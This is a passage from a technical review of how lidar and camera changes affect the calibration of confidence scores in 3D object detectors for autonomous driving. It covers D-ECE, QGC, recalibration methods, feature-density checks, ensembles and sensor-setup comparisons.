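With the sparser lidar, the detector misses 40 more cars, but D-ECE is still zero because the scores of the remaining boxes are exactly right. Each confidence score belongs to a box, so an object that the detector never found has no score. The drop from 90 boxes to 40 would be a warning in a test, but on the road the software has no true count of cars to compare with.

With the new camera, the number of boxes and their scores are the same as before, but 81 of the 90 boxes are wrong. D-ECE shows this clearly, but computing it requires labelled data from the new camera, and a vehicle on the road has no labels.

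Conde, Lopes and Premebida (2023), in *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection*, propose measures that include missed objects. One of them is the quadratic global calibration score:

QGC = Σ_correct (1 − s)² + Σ_false s² + number of missed objects

In the example, QGC (lower is better) is 42 for the old sensor, 74 for the sparser lidar and 143 for the new camera. When Conde and colleagues added noise and blur to photographs, QGC rose steadily, while D-ECE rose slightly and then fell at the strongest levels. But QGC combines missed cars and wrong scores in one number. Most of the sparser lidar's 74 comes from the 68 cars it missed, so QGC is most useful alongside D-ECE and recall.

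### Average precision and score thresholds

AP can't replace these measures, because it uses scores only to rank the boxes. In *Beyond Classification* (2023), the image detectors RetinaNet and FCOS had the same AP for medium-sized objects, but FCOS had better-calibrated scores.

Miscalibration lowers AP only if it changes how the boxes rank by score. This can happen when the error differs between groups of objects. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) examines errors that vary with size. If a new lidar lowered the scores of distant cars much more than those of nearby false alarms, some real cars would rank below the false alarms and AP would fall.

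Even when AP stays the same, the vehicle could miss more objects. Driving software usually ignores boxes that score below a fixed threshold, and Küppers notes that object tracking uses scores to decide which tracks to keep. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a sparser lidar lowers all scores by a quarter. A pedestrian's box that used to score 0.6 now scores 0.45, so the software discards it even though the detector still finds the person.

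Engineers could lower the threshold, but setting it too low lets in false alarms, and they would need labelled data from the new sensor to choose it well. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* reports that the best threshold ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 in one set of tests, depending on the dataset and the detector.

D-ECE also depends on a threshold, because it usually covers only the boxes that score above it. In the example with 100 cars, some of the missing cars might have boxes that score just below the threshold. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) cites a related criticism by Kuzucu and colleagues of the common practice of reporting D-ECE together with AP. The two measures often cover different sets of boxes, the results are sensitive to the threshold, and D-ECE ignores missed objects.

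### Two hypotheses about scores after a sensor change

A lidar with fewer beams should lower a detector's scores. Distant objects already have few points in the training scans, and candidates with few points are more often false alarms, so training favours low scores for them. On a sparser lidar, nearer objects also have few points, so their scores should fall too. Precision might not fall even as more boxes drop below the threshold, as in the middle column of the example. Lu and colleagues applied a similar idea when they used low confidence to find beam counts that their detector couldn't yet handle.

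This hypothesis could fail because a nearby car scanned by a sparse lidar has its points on fewer rings than a distant car scanned by a dense one, and that pattern may raise or lower the network's confidence. It also doesn't cover a lidar that is mounted higher or reports intensity on a different scale, since such a lidar may put just as many points on each object.

Scores should stay high when a camera has a new focal length. In the example with the longer lens, the image is sharp and the car's size in pixels is similar to sizes in the training data, so the network still detects a car with about the same score, even though the box is 15 m off (last column).

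A change in camera height may have a similar effect. When Kumar and colleagues tested GUP Net with a higher or lower camera, it still detected most of the cars, but their AP results can't show whether its confidence scores changed.

The camera hypothesis is less certain for bird's-eye-view detectors, which compute scores from features on the map. In the same example, the car is 60 pixels wide in the image. If the detector places those pixels at 30 m and uses the correct new focal length, the 1.8 m wide car covers only 1.2 m on the map. That is unusually narrow for a car, so the score might fall along with the accuracy.

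## What measurements show about confidence after a sensor change

Removing lidar beams makes a detector's confidence scores much less reliable, even if engineers have corrected those scores on normal data. This is the most direct result available. The evidence for cameras is indirect, because none of the studies described so far on lens, height or rig changes reports how the scores behaved.

### Detection scores on scans with fewer beams

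Beemelmanns and colleagues tested two detectors trained on nuScenes. PETR uses six cameras, and the other detector has the same design but processes lidar scans with the encoder from SECOND. The altered test data came from MultiCorrupt, a benchmark that changes nuScenes recordings to imitate bad weather and sensor faults at three levels of severity.

D-ECE is the average gap between confidence scores and precision, measured here over all classes and over minimum scores from 0.05 to 0.60. For the camera detector, it rose from 8.6% on normal recordings to an average of 13.0% on the altered ones. For the lidar detector, it rose from 15.5% to an average of 22.5%.

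Engineers can reduce such errors without retraining the detector through recalibration, which fits a function that converts each raw score to a corrected one. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw output z by a constant T before the sigmoid turns it into a score, so a T above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5. Platt scaling replaces z with a · z + b. Isotonic regression fits a curve that never decreases. If 60% of the boxes with scores near 0.8 are correct, it maps 0.8 to 0.6. These methods keep the order of the scores within a class, apart from any ties they create, so AP hardly changes.

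Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted each method on 40% of the normal nuScenes validation data, separately for every class. The table shows the lidar detector's D-ECE after fitting, in percent. The last column shows the results with an added correction for unfamiliar features.

| Test data | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Isotonic with feature density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
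| Normal | 7.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Fewer points | 10.6 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.1 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Fog | 13.1 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| Snow | 14.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| Fewer beams | 15.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 6.8 |
| Spatial misalignment | 16.4 | 10.8 | 11.0 | 9.3 |

With fewer lidar beams, the calibration error after isotonic regression was more than four times as large as on normal scans. The detector and the source recordings were the same, so the missing beams must account for most of the increase. Only spatial misalignment, which simulates an error in the sensor's position, increased the error more.

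Removing points did less harm than removing beams. This agrees with Richter and colleagues' finding that a detector depends on the arrangement of points as well as their number. But the two changes may not remove the same share of points.

These results don't show whether scores fall when a lidar has fewer beams. D-ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and precision, but not which is higher. With a gap of 8.6 points, a score of 0.80 could go with a precision of about 0.71 or 0.89. The scores may have fallen, but by less than precision did. Lu and colleagues used low confidence to choose beam counts for training, but don't report the scores.

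The predicted position uncertainties became less reliable too. After temperature scaling, the miscalibration area for box centres was 1.5% on normal scans, 4.8% with fewer points and 6.0% with fewer beams. This measure covers only correct detections, so the uncertainty estimates were worse even for objects the detector had found.

### Why point labelling gives a milder result

Segmentation networks, which assign a class to every lidar point, seem much less affected by missing beams. *Calib3D* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) measured the score calibration of 28 such networks and tested one of them, the voxel network MinkUNet, on altered scans from the Robo3D benchmark. Robo3D imitates missing beams by deleting all the points of some beams. It imitates another sensor by deleting beams and thinning out the points on the remaining ones.

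The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in percent, without recalibration. SemanticKITTI is a version of KITTI with a label for every point.

| Test data | nuScenes | SemanticKITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Original scans | 2.45 | 3.04 |
| Missing beams | 2.58 | 2.87 |
| Simulated other sensor | 4.25 | 3.15 |
| Fog | 5.52 | 12.66 |
| Motion blur | 9.54 | 11.31 |
| Interference between sensors | 13.64 | 4.93 |
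| Snow | 13.79 | 7.10 |

Missing beams changed the expected calibration error (ECE) by less than 0.2 percentage points on both nuScenes and SemanticKITTI. Simulating a different sensor clearly raised the ECE on nuScenes, where the original lidar has only 32 beams, but hardly changed it on SemanticKITTI. A stable ECE can mean that the network remained accurate or that its confidence fell along with its accuracy.

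Either way, we can't conclude much about object detection from this result. A segmentation network scores every point in the scan, and the test leaves out points on deleted beams. If a pedestrian loses all their points, that miss isn't counted in the ECE. A detector, by contrast, has to determine whether the few points that remain on a pedestrian are a person and where to place the bounding box.

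ECE also gives every point the same weight, so it mostly reflects large surfaces such as roads and buildings. Suppose a nuScenes scan has 34,000 points, 20 of them on a pedestrian. If the network went from labelling all 20 correctly to getting them all wrong with the same confidence, the scan's ECE would rise by at most 0.06 percentage points.

When Kong and colleagues grouped the points in these tests by distance, accuracy was lower at medium and long range, but confidence didn't fall to match. This matters for detection because the idea that a sparser lidar lowers a detector's scores assumes that networks learn to be less confident where points are scarce. The tested networks had learned this only partly, even on their original sensor.

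Kong and colleagues therefore make the temperature depend on distance:

T_point = (k₁ · d + k₂) · T

Here d is the point's distance, and k₁ and k₂ are fitted constants. T takes one of two values, the larger for predictions that are already uncertain. With a different sensor simulated on nuScenes, this distance-based method reduced ECE from 4.25% to 3.20%, while ordinary temperature scaling reduced it only to 4.15%. On SemanticKITTI, the distance-based method reduced ECE from 3.15% to 2.96%.

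### A detector moved to another dataset

Feng and colleagues came closest to testing scores on a different real lidar. They trained a PIXOR-based detector on KITTI, recorded with a 64-beam lidar, and ran it on nuScenes, recorded with a 32-beam lidar. The detector predicts a class score, plus an uncertainty for each of the six values that describe the box. The table shows the ECE averaged over these seven outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

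| Recalibration | KITTI | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.159 | 0.218 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on KITTI | 0.059 | 0.126 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted on KITTI | 0.011 | 0.120 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on 1% of nuScenes | – | 0.078 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted on 1% of nuScenes | – | 0.030 |

Recalibration functions fitted on KITTI nearly halved the error on nuScenes, and Feng and colleagues conclude that recalibration generalises well. But the error after isotonic regression was still about 11 times as large on nuScenes as on KITTI. A company that relied on the KITTI result would greatly overestimate how reliable the outputs are on a new vehicle.

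Recalibrating with a small labelled sample from the new dataset corrected most of the loss of calibration. However, in a separate test on KITTI, isotonic regression worked with 1% of the recalibration data but became much worse with 0.4%. Temperature scaling still worked with 0.4%, probably because it fits only one constant for each output.

The larger error on nuScenes could also come from the locations and weather, which changed along with the sensor. Location alone can affect calibration. Beemelmanns and colleagues trained and recalibrated PETR on the Boston recordings in nuScenes, then tested it on the Singapore recordings, which have the same camera setup. D-ECE after isotonic regression was 5.1%, compared with 3.0% in their main test, where the training data included both cities.

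The average of seven outputs also doesn't show how the class score changed. On KITTI, the class score's ECE before recalibration was 0.109, lower than that of most of the box uncertainties. Feng and colleagues give no separate value for nuScenes, so the increase in the average from 0.159 to 0.218 could come mainly from the box uncertainties.

### Indirect evidence for cameras

*Query2Uncertainty*, by Beemelmanns and colleagues, reports results for camera images altered by snow, fog, motion blur, and too much or too little brightness. None of these alterations changes the focal length, position or number of cameras. The increase in D-ECE from 8.6% to 13.0% is therefore evidence about image quality, not about a new camera rig.

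Their results on normal data are more relevant to a change of lens. After isotonic regression, the camera detector had a D-ECE of 3.0%, but its location-aware error, LaECE, was 22.9%. The lidar detector's values were 1.9% and 9.1%. The camera detector's scores closely matched the share of boxes that counted as correct but didn't reflect how far those boxes were from the true positions. One would expect this if the scores depend mainly on how clearly an object is visible.

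*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) cites an experiment by Oksuz and colleagues, who trained 2D object detectors on nuImages and tested them on BDD45K, a set of driving images from other cameras. At the chosen score threshold, one detector missed 58.1% of the objects, but only 13.2% of the boxes it returned were wrong. Most of the errors were misses, as with the sparser lidar described earlier.

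This pattern may not carry over to 3D detection. In the longer-lens example, the 2D box around the car is correct, but the 3D box is 15 m too close. The misplaced box counts as a false alarm and the car counts as a miss, so precision would fall along with recall. The transfer to BDD45K also changed the places and weather, so the cameras can't explain all of the misses.

Taylor and colleagues also show that a detector with a fixed confidence threshold can miss more objects when images change. Using images from clear days, they chose a threshold at which the 2D detector YOLOv8x should miss at most 20% of objects. At night, it missed 28% to 36%. Lowering the threshold to bring misses back to 20% produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, depending on the weather. If a camera change affected scores as much as darkness does, a new threshold alone wouldn't fix the detector.

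Researchers who have measured AP on a new camera rig already have a score for every box, so they could test the effect of the camera change on confidence directly by also publishing the average score, precision and recall at a fixed threshold, and D-ECE. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026) recommends separate measurements of this kind for 2D detectors: how many objects get a candidate box, how accurate the classes are when the true boxes are given, how far matched boxes are off, and how well the scores are calibrated. For a new focal length, these measurements would show whether the detector is missing cars or confidently putting them in the wrong place.

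### Detecting unfamiliar features

Since the confidence score may not reveal a problem, another option is to check whether the network's internal features resemble those from training. Beemelmanns and colleagues do this with the object queries, vectors of 256 numbers that each describe one candidate object. They collect the queries of all correct detections in the training data and, for each class, fit a normalizing flow, a network that estimates how common a given vector is (its density).

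For a new candidate, they convert the logarithm of the density to a scale from 0 to 1 and compare it with typical values:

z_dens = (density of the new query − mean density) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation come from the data used for recalibration. A strongly negative z_dens means that the query is unlike those of known objects. In temperature scaling, this value adjusts the temperature for each box:

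T_box = T · (1 + γ · tanh(k · z_dens))

The constant k comes from the fit, and γ limits the size of the correction. With γ = 0.2, as in the main tests, the temperature can change by at most 20%. A rise from 1 to 1.2 would lower a score of 0.90 to 0.86. The isotonic version adds a multiple of z_dens to the score before fitting the curve.

Density reduced the average D-ECE of isotonic regression on altered data only slightly, from 7.4% to 7.2% for the camera detector and from 7.1% to 6.9% for the lidar detector. The effect varied by type of alteration. The error fell from 8.6% to 6.8% with fewer beams but rose from 7.4% to 9.0% in snow. The method may therefore be more useful for a change of lidar than it is on average.

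Beemelmanns and colleagues designed the correction to lower confidence for unfamiliar queries. If lowering confidence made the scores more accurate with fewer beams, they were probably too high before. This isn't conclusive, because the correction also changes the scores of familiar candidates.

The gain may be small because all the constants come from normal recordings. These contain few unfamiliar queries, so the fit has little information about how far the scores should fall. The limit on the correction, γ, seems a less likely reason, because raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 only reduced the lidar detector's error with temperature scaling from 13.0% to 12.7%.

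Density could also be used as an alarm, without changing any scores. When Beemelmanns and colleagues brightened images in steps, each step moved the densities further from their normal values. A company could look for a similar drift on a new vehicle without labelling any data. It would still have to find out how much drift is dangerous. A new focal length might also cause little drift, because a distant car seen through a longer lens can resemble a nearer car in the training data.

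### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same data. If their predictions for a box differ, the detection is probably uncertain. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble by running one network several times, each time with different randomly chosen parts switched off.

Beemelmanns and colleagues tested both methods on normal data but not on the altered recordings, and neither improved the confidence scores. The camera detector's calibration error (D-ECE) rose from 8.6% to 9.1% with six networks and to 9.5% with six dropout runs. The lidar detector's rose from 15.5% to 16.0% and 16.5%. Accuracy fell too, with the ensemble lowering the camera detector's mAP from 38.3 to 33.2. The software has to decide which boxes from the different runs belong to the same object, and in crowded scenes it often merged neighbouring objects.

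Disagreement can still help to sort correct boxes from wrong ones. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, trained four PointPillars networks on KITTI and another four on nuScenes. For each detected car, they calculated

u = 1 − average IoU between all pairs of the networks' boxes

The system then rejects every box whose u exceeds a threshold. Patel and Jung chose thresholds meant to keep the share of wrong boxes among accepted boxes below a limit, then tested whether the limit still held under other conditions.

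A threshold chosen on nuScenes for a limit of 10% was too lenient on KITTI, where it accepted about 25% of the wrong boxes, compared with 8% on nuScenes. The KITTI networks generally agreed more closely, with a median u for correct boxes of 0.12, compared with 0.23 on nuScenes. Yet u separated correct from wrong boxes better on KITTI. The area under the ROC curve, the usual measure of separation, was 0.91 on KITTI and 0.75 on nuScenes. An engineer who looked only at that measure would have expected the threshold to work well.

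This experiment used separate networks for each dataset, so it doesn't show what happens to one detector on a new lidar. It is closer to the case of a company that retrains its detector for the new sensor but keeps the old threshold. In the opposite direction, a strict threshold chosen on KITTI for a limit of 1% stayed within that limit on nuScenes, but it rejected nearly every car, which made the detector useless.

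With the same networks and sensor, 19% of the boxes closer than about 21 m on nuScenes were wrong, compared with 51% of those further away. Disagreement was also a weaker signal of error for the distant cars, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.66 rather than 0.73. Distant cars have fewer lidar points, as nearer cars would on a sparser lidar. Changing to a sparser lidar may therefore weaken the signal while errors become more common.

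The thresholds failed these tests when Patel and Jung treated every frame as an independent sample. Frames from the same drive resemble each other, however, and when they counted whole recordings instead, the datasets were too small to show that any transferred threshold had failed. The minimum number of independent recordings needed to show that the share of wrong boxes is below a limit α is

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

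where δ is the accepted probability of error. At a limit of 1%, choosing a threshold takes at least 299 recordings and testing it takes another 368, even if none contains a wrong box. The nuScenes validation set has 150. At a limit of 10%, the minimum is 29 and 36. A company can therefore check a loose limit on a new vehicle fairly cheaply, but a strict one requires a large recording campaign.

Ensembles have a further weakness when the focal length changes. All the networks learned distance from the same cameras, so they can all make the same mistake. If they all place the car from the earlier example at 30 m instead of 45 m, they agree almost perfectly, and u is close to 0.

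### Disagreement between detectors or sensors

Detectors that work in different ways are less likely to make the same error. *Test-time Correction* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares the outputs of a camera-based 3D detector and a 2D detector. If an object has a 2D box but no matching 3D box, the system treats it as missed. It stores the part of the image showing the object and uses it to help the 3D detector find the object in later frames. With this and other feedback, such as user clicks, mAP on nuScenes rose by 2.4 to 9.7 points, depending on the detector.

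The comparison can reveal a missing object, which has no confidence score. Whether it reveals a wrong distance depends on how closely the boxes must match. In the longer-lens example, the car's 2D box measures 60 × 50 pixels and the misplaced 3D box projects to 90 × 75 pixels, so their IoU is 0.44. A check that requires an IoU of 0.5 would flag the error, but one that requires only some overlap would miss it. Zhang and colleagues tested their system only with the nuScenes cameras, so how well it works after a lens change is unknown.

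Comparing cameras with lidar should work better for distance, because lidar measures it directly. If the lidar detector places cars at 30, 45 and 60 m and the camera detector places the same cars at 20, 30 and 40 m, the ratio is always 1.5. A constant ratio points to a wrong or unfamiliar focal length, whereas ordinary errors would scatter in both directions. The comparison needs no labels, but it needs two separate detectors. A network that combines both sensors before detecting objects produces only one set of boxes, so there is nothing to compare. The method also can't reveal cars that both detectors miss.

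### Checking the sensor setup

Engineers can recognise many sensor changes before running the detector by comparing the new vehicle's sensor setup with the one used to record the training data. The calibration file gives the focal length, position and direction of every camera. The lidar's specification gives its beam angles, and a short recording provides the remaining details.

| What to compare with the training data | Source | Problem that a difference can cause |
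|---|---|---|
| Focal length after resizing | calibration file and image settings | distances wrong by a constant factor |
| Camera height and tilt | calibration file | wrong distances from the position in the image |
| Angles between lidar beams | specification or recorded points | fewer rings on each object |
| Height of the road in the point cloud | recorded points | objects at unfamiliar heights |
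| Range of intensity values | recorded points | missed objects, especially small ones |

For camera rigs, the Rig Contrastive Distance of Bader and colleagues combines several of these differences in one number. For each pair of cameras, with weights λ, it calculates

cost = λ_t · distance between positions + λ_r · angle between directions + λ_f · difference in field of view

The full measure is

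RigCD = a · average cost of matched pairs + (1 − a) · |N₁ − N₂| / max(N₁, N₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of cameras, and a sets the balance between the two terms. Changing from six cameras to five makes the second term 0.17. The measure failed for Fast-BEV, so a company would have to test it on its own detector before relying on it.

These checks don't use the network's confidence, so overconfidence doesn't affect them. But they require correct calibration values. If the calibration file still contains the old focal length after a lens change, the comparison shows no difference. Comparing camera and lidar distances could catch that error.

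The total number of points per scan is a poor test of the sensor because it also depends on the surroundings. A narrow street, for example, returns more points than an open field. The angles between neighbouring beams hardly depend on the scene, so they are a better test.

Changing the sensor setup doesn't always reduce performance much. In the UniDrive simulations, BEVFusion-C performed well with moved cameras but not with new lenses. Engineers therefore have to base alarm thresholds on the performance loss measured for each kind of change, which requires labelled or simulated data.
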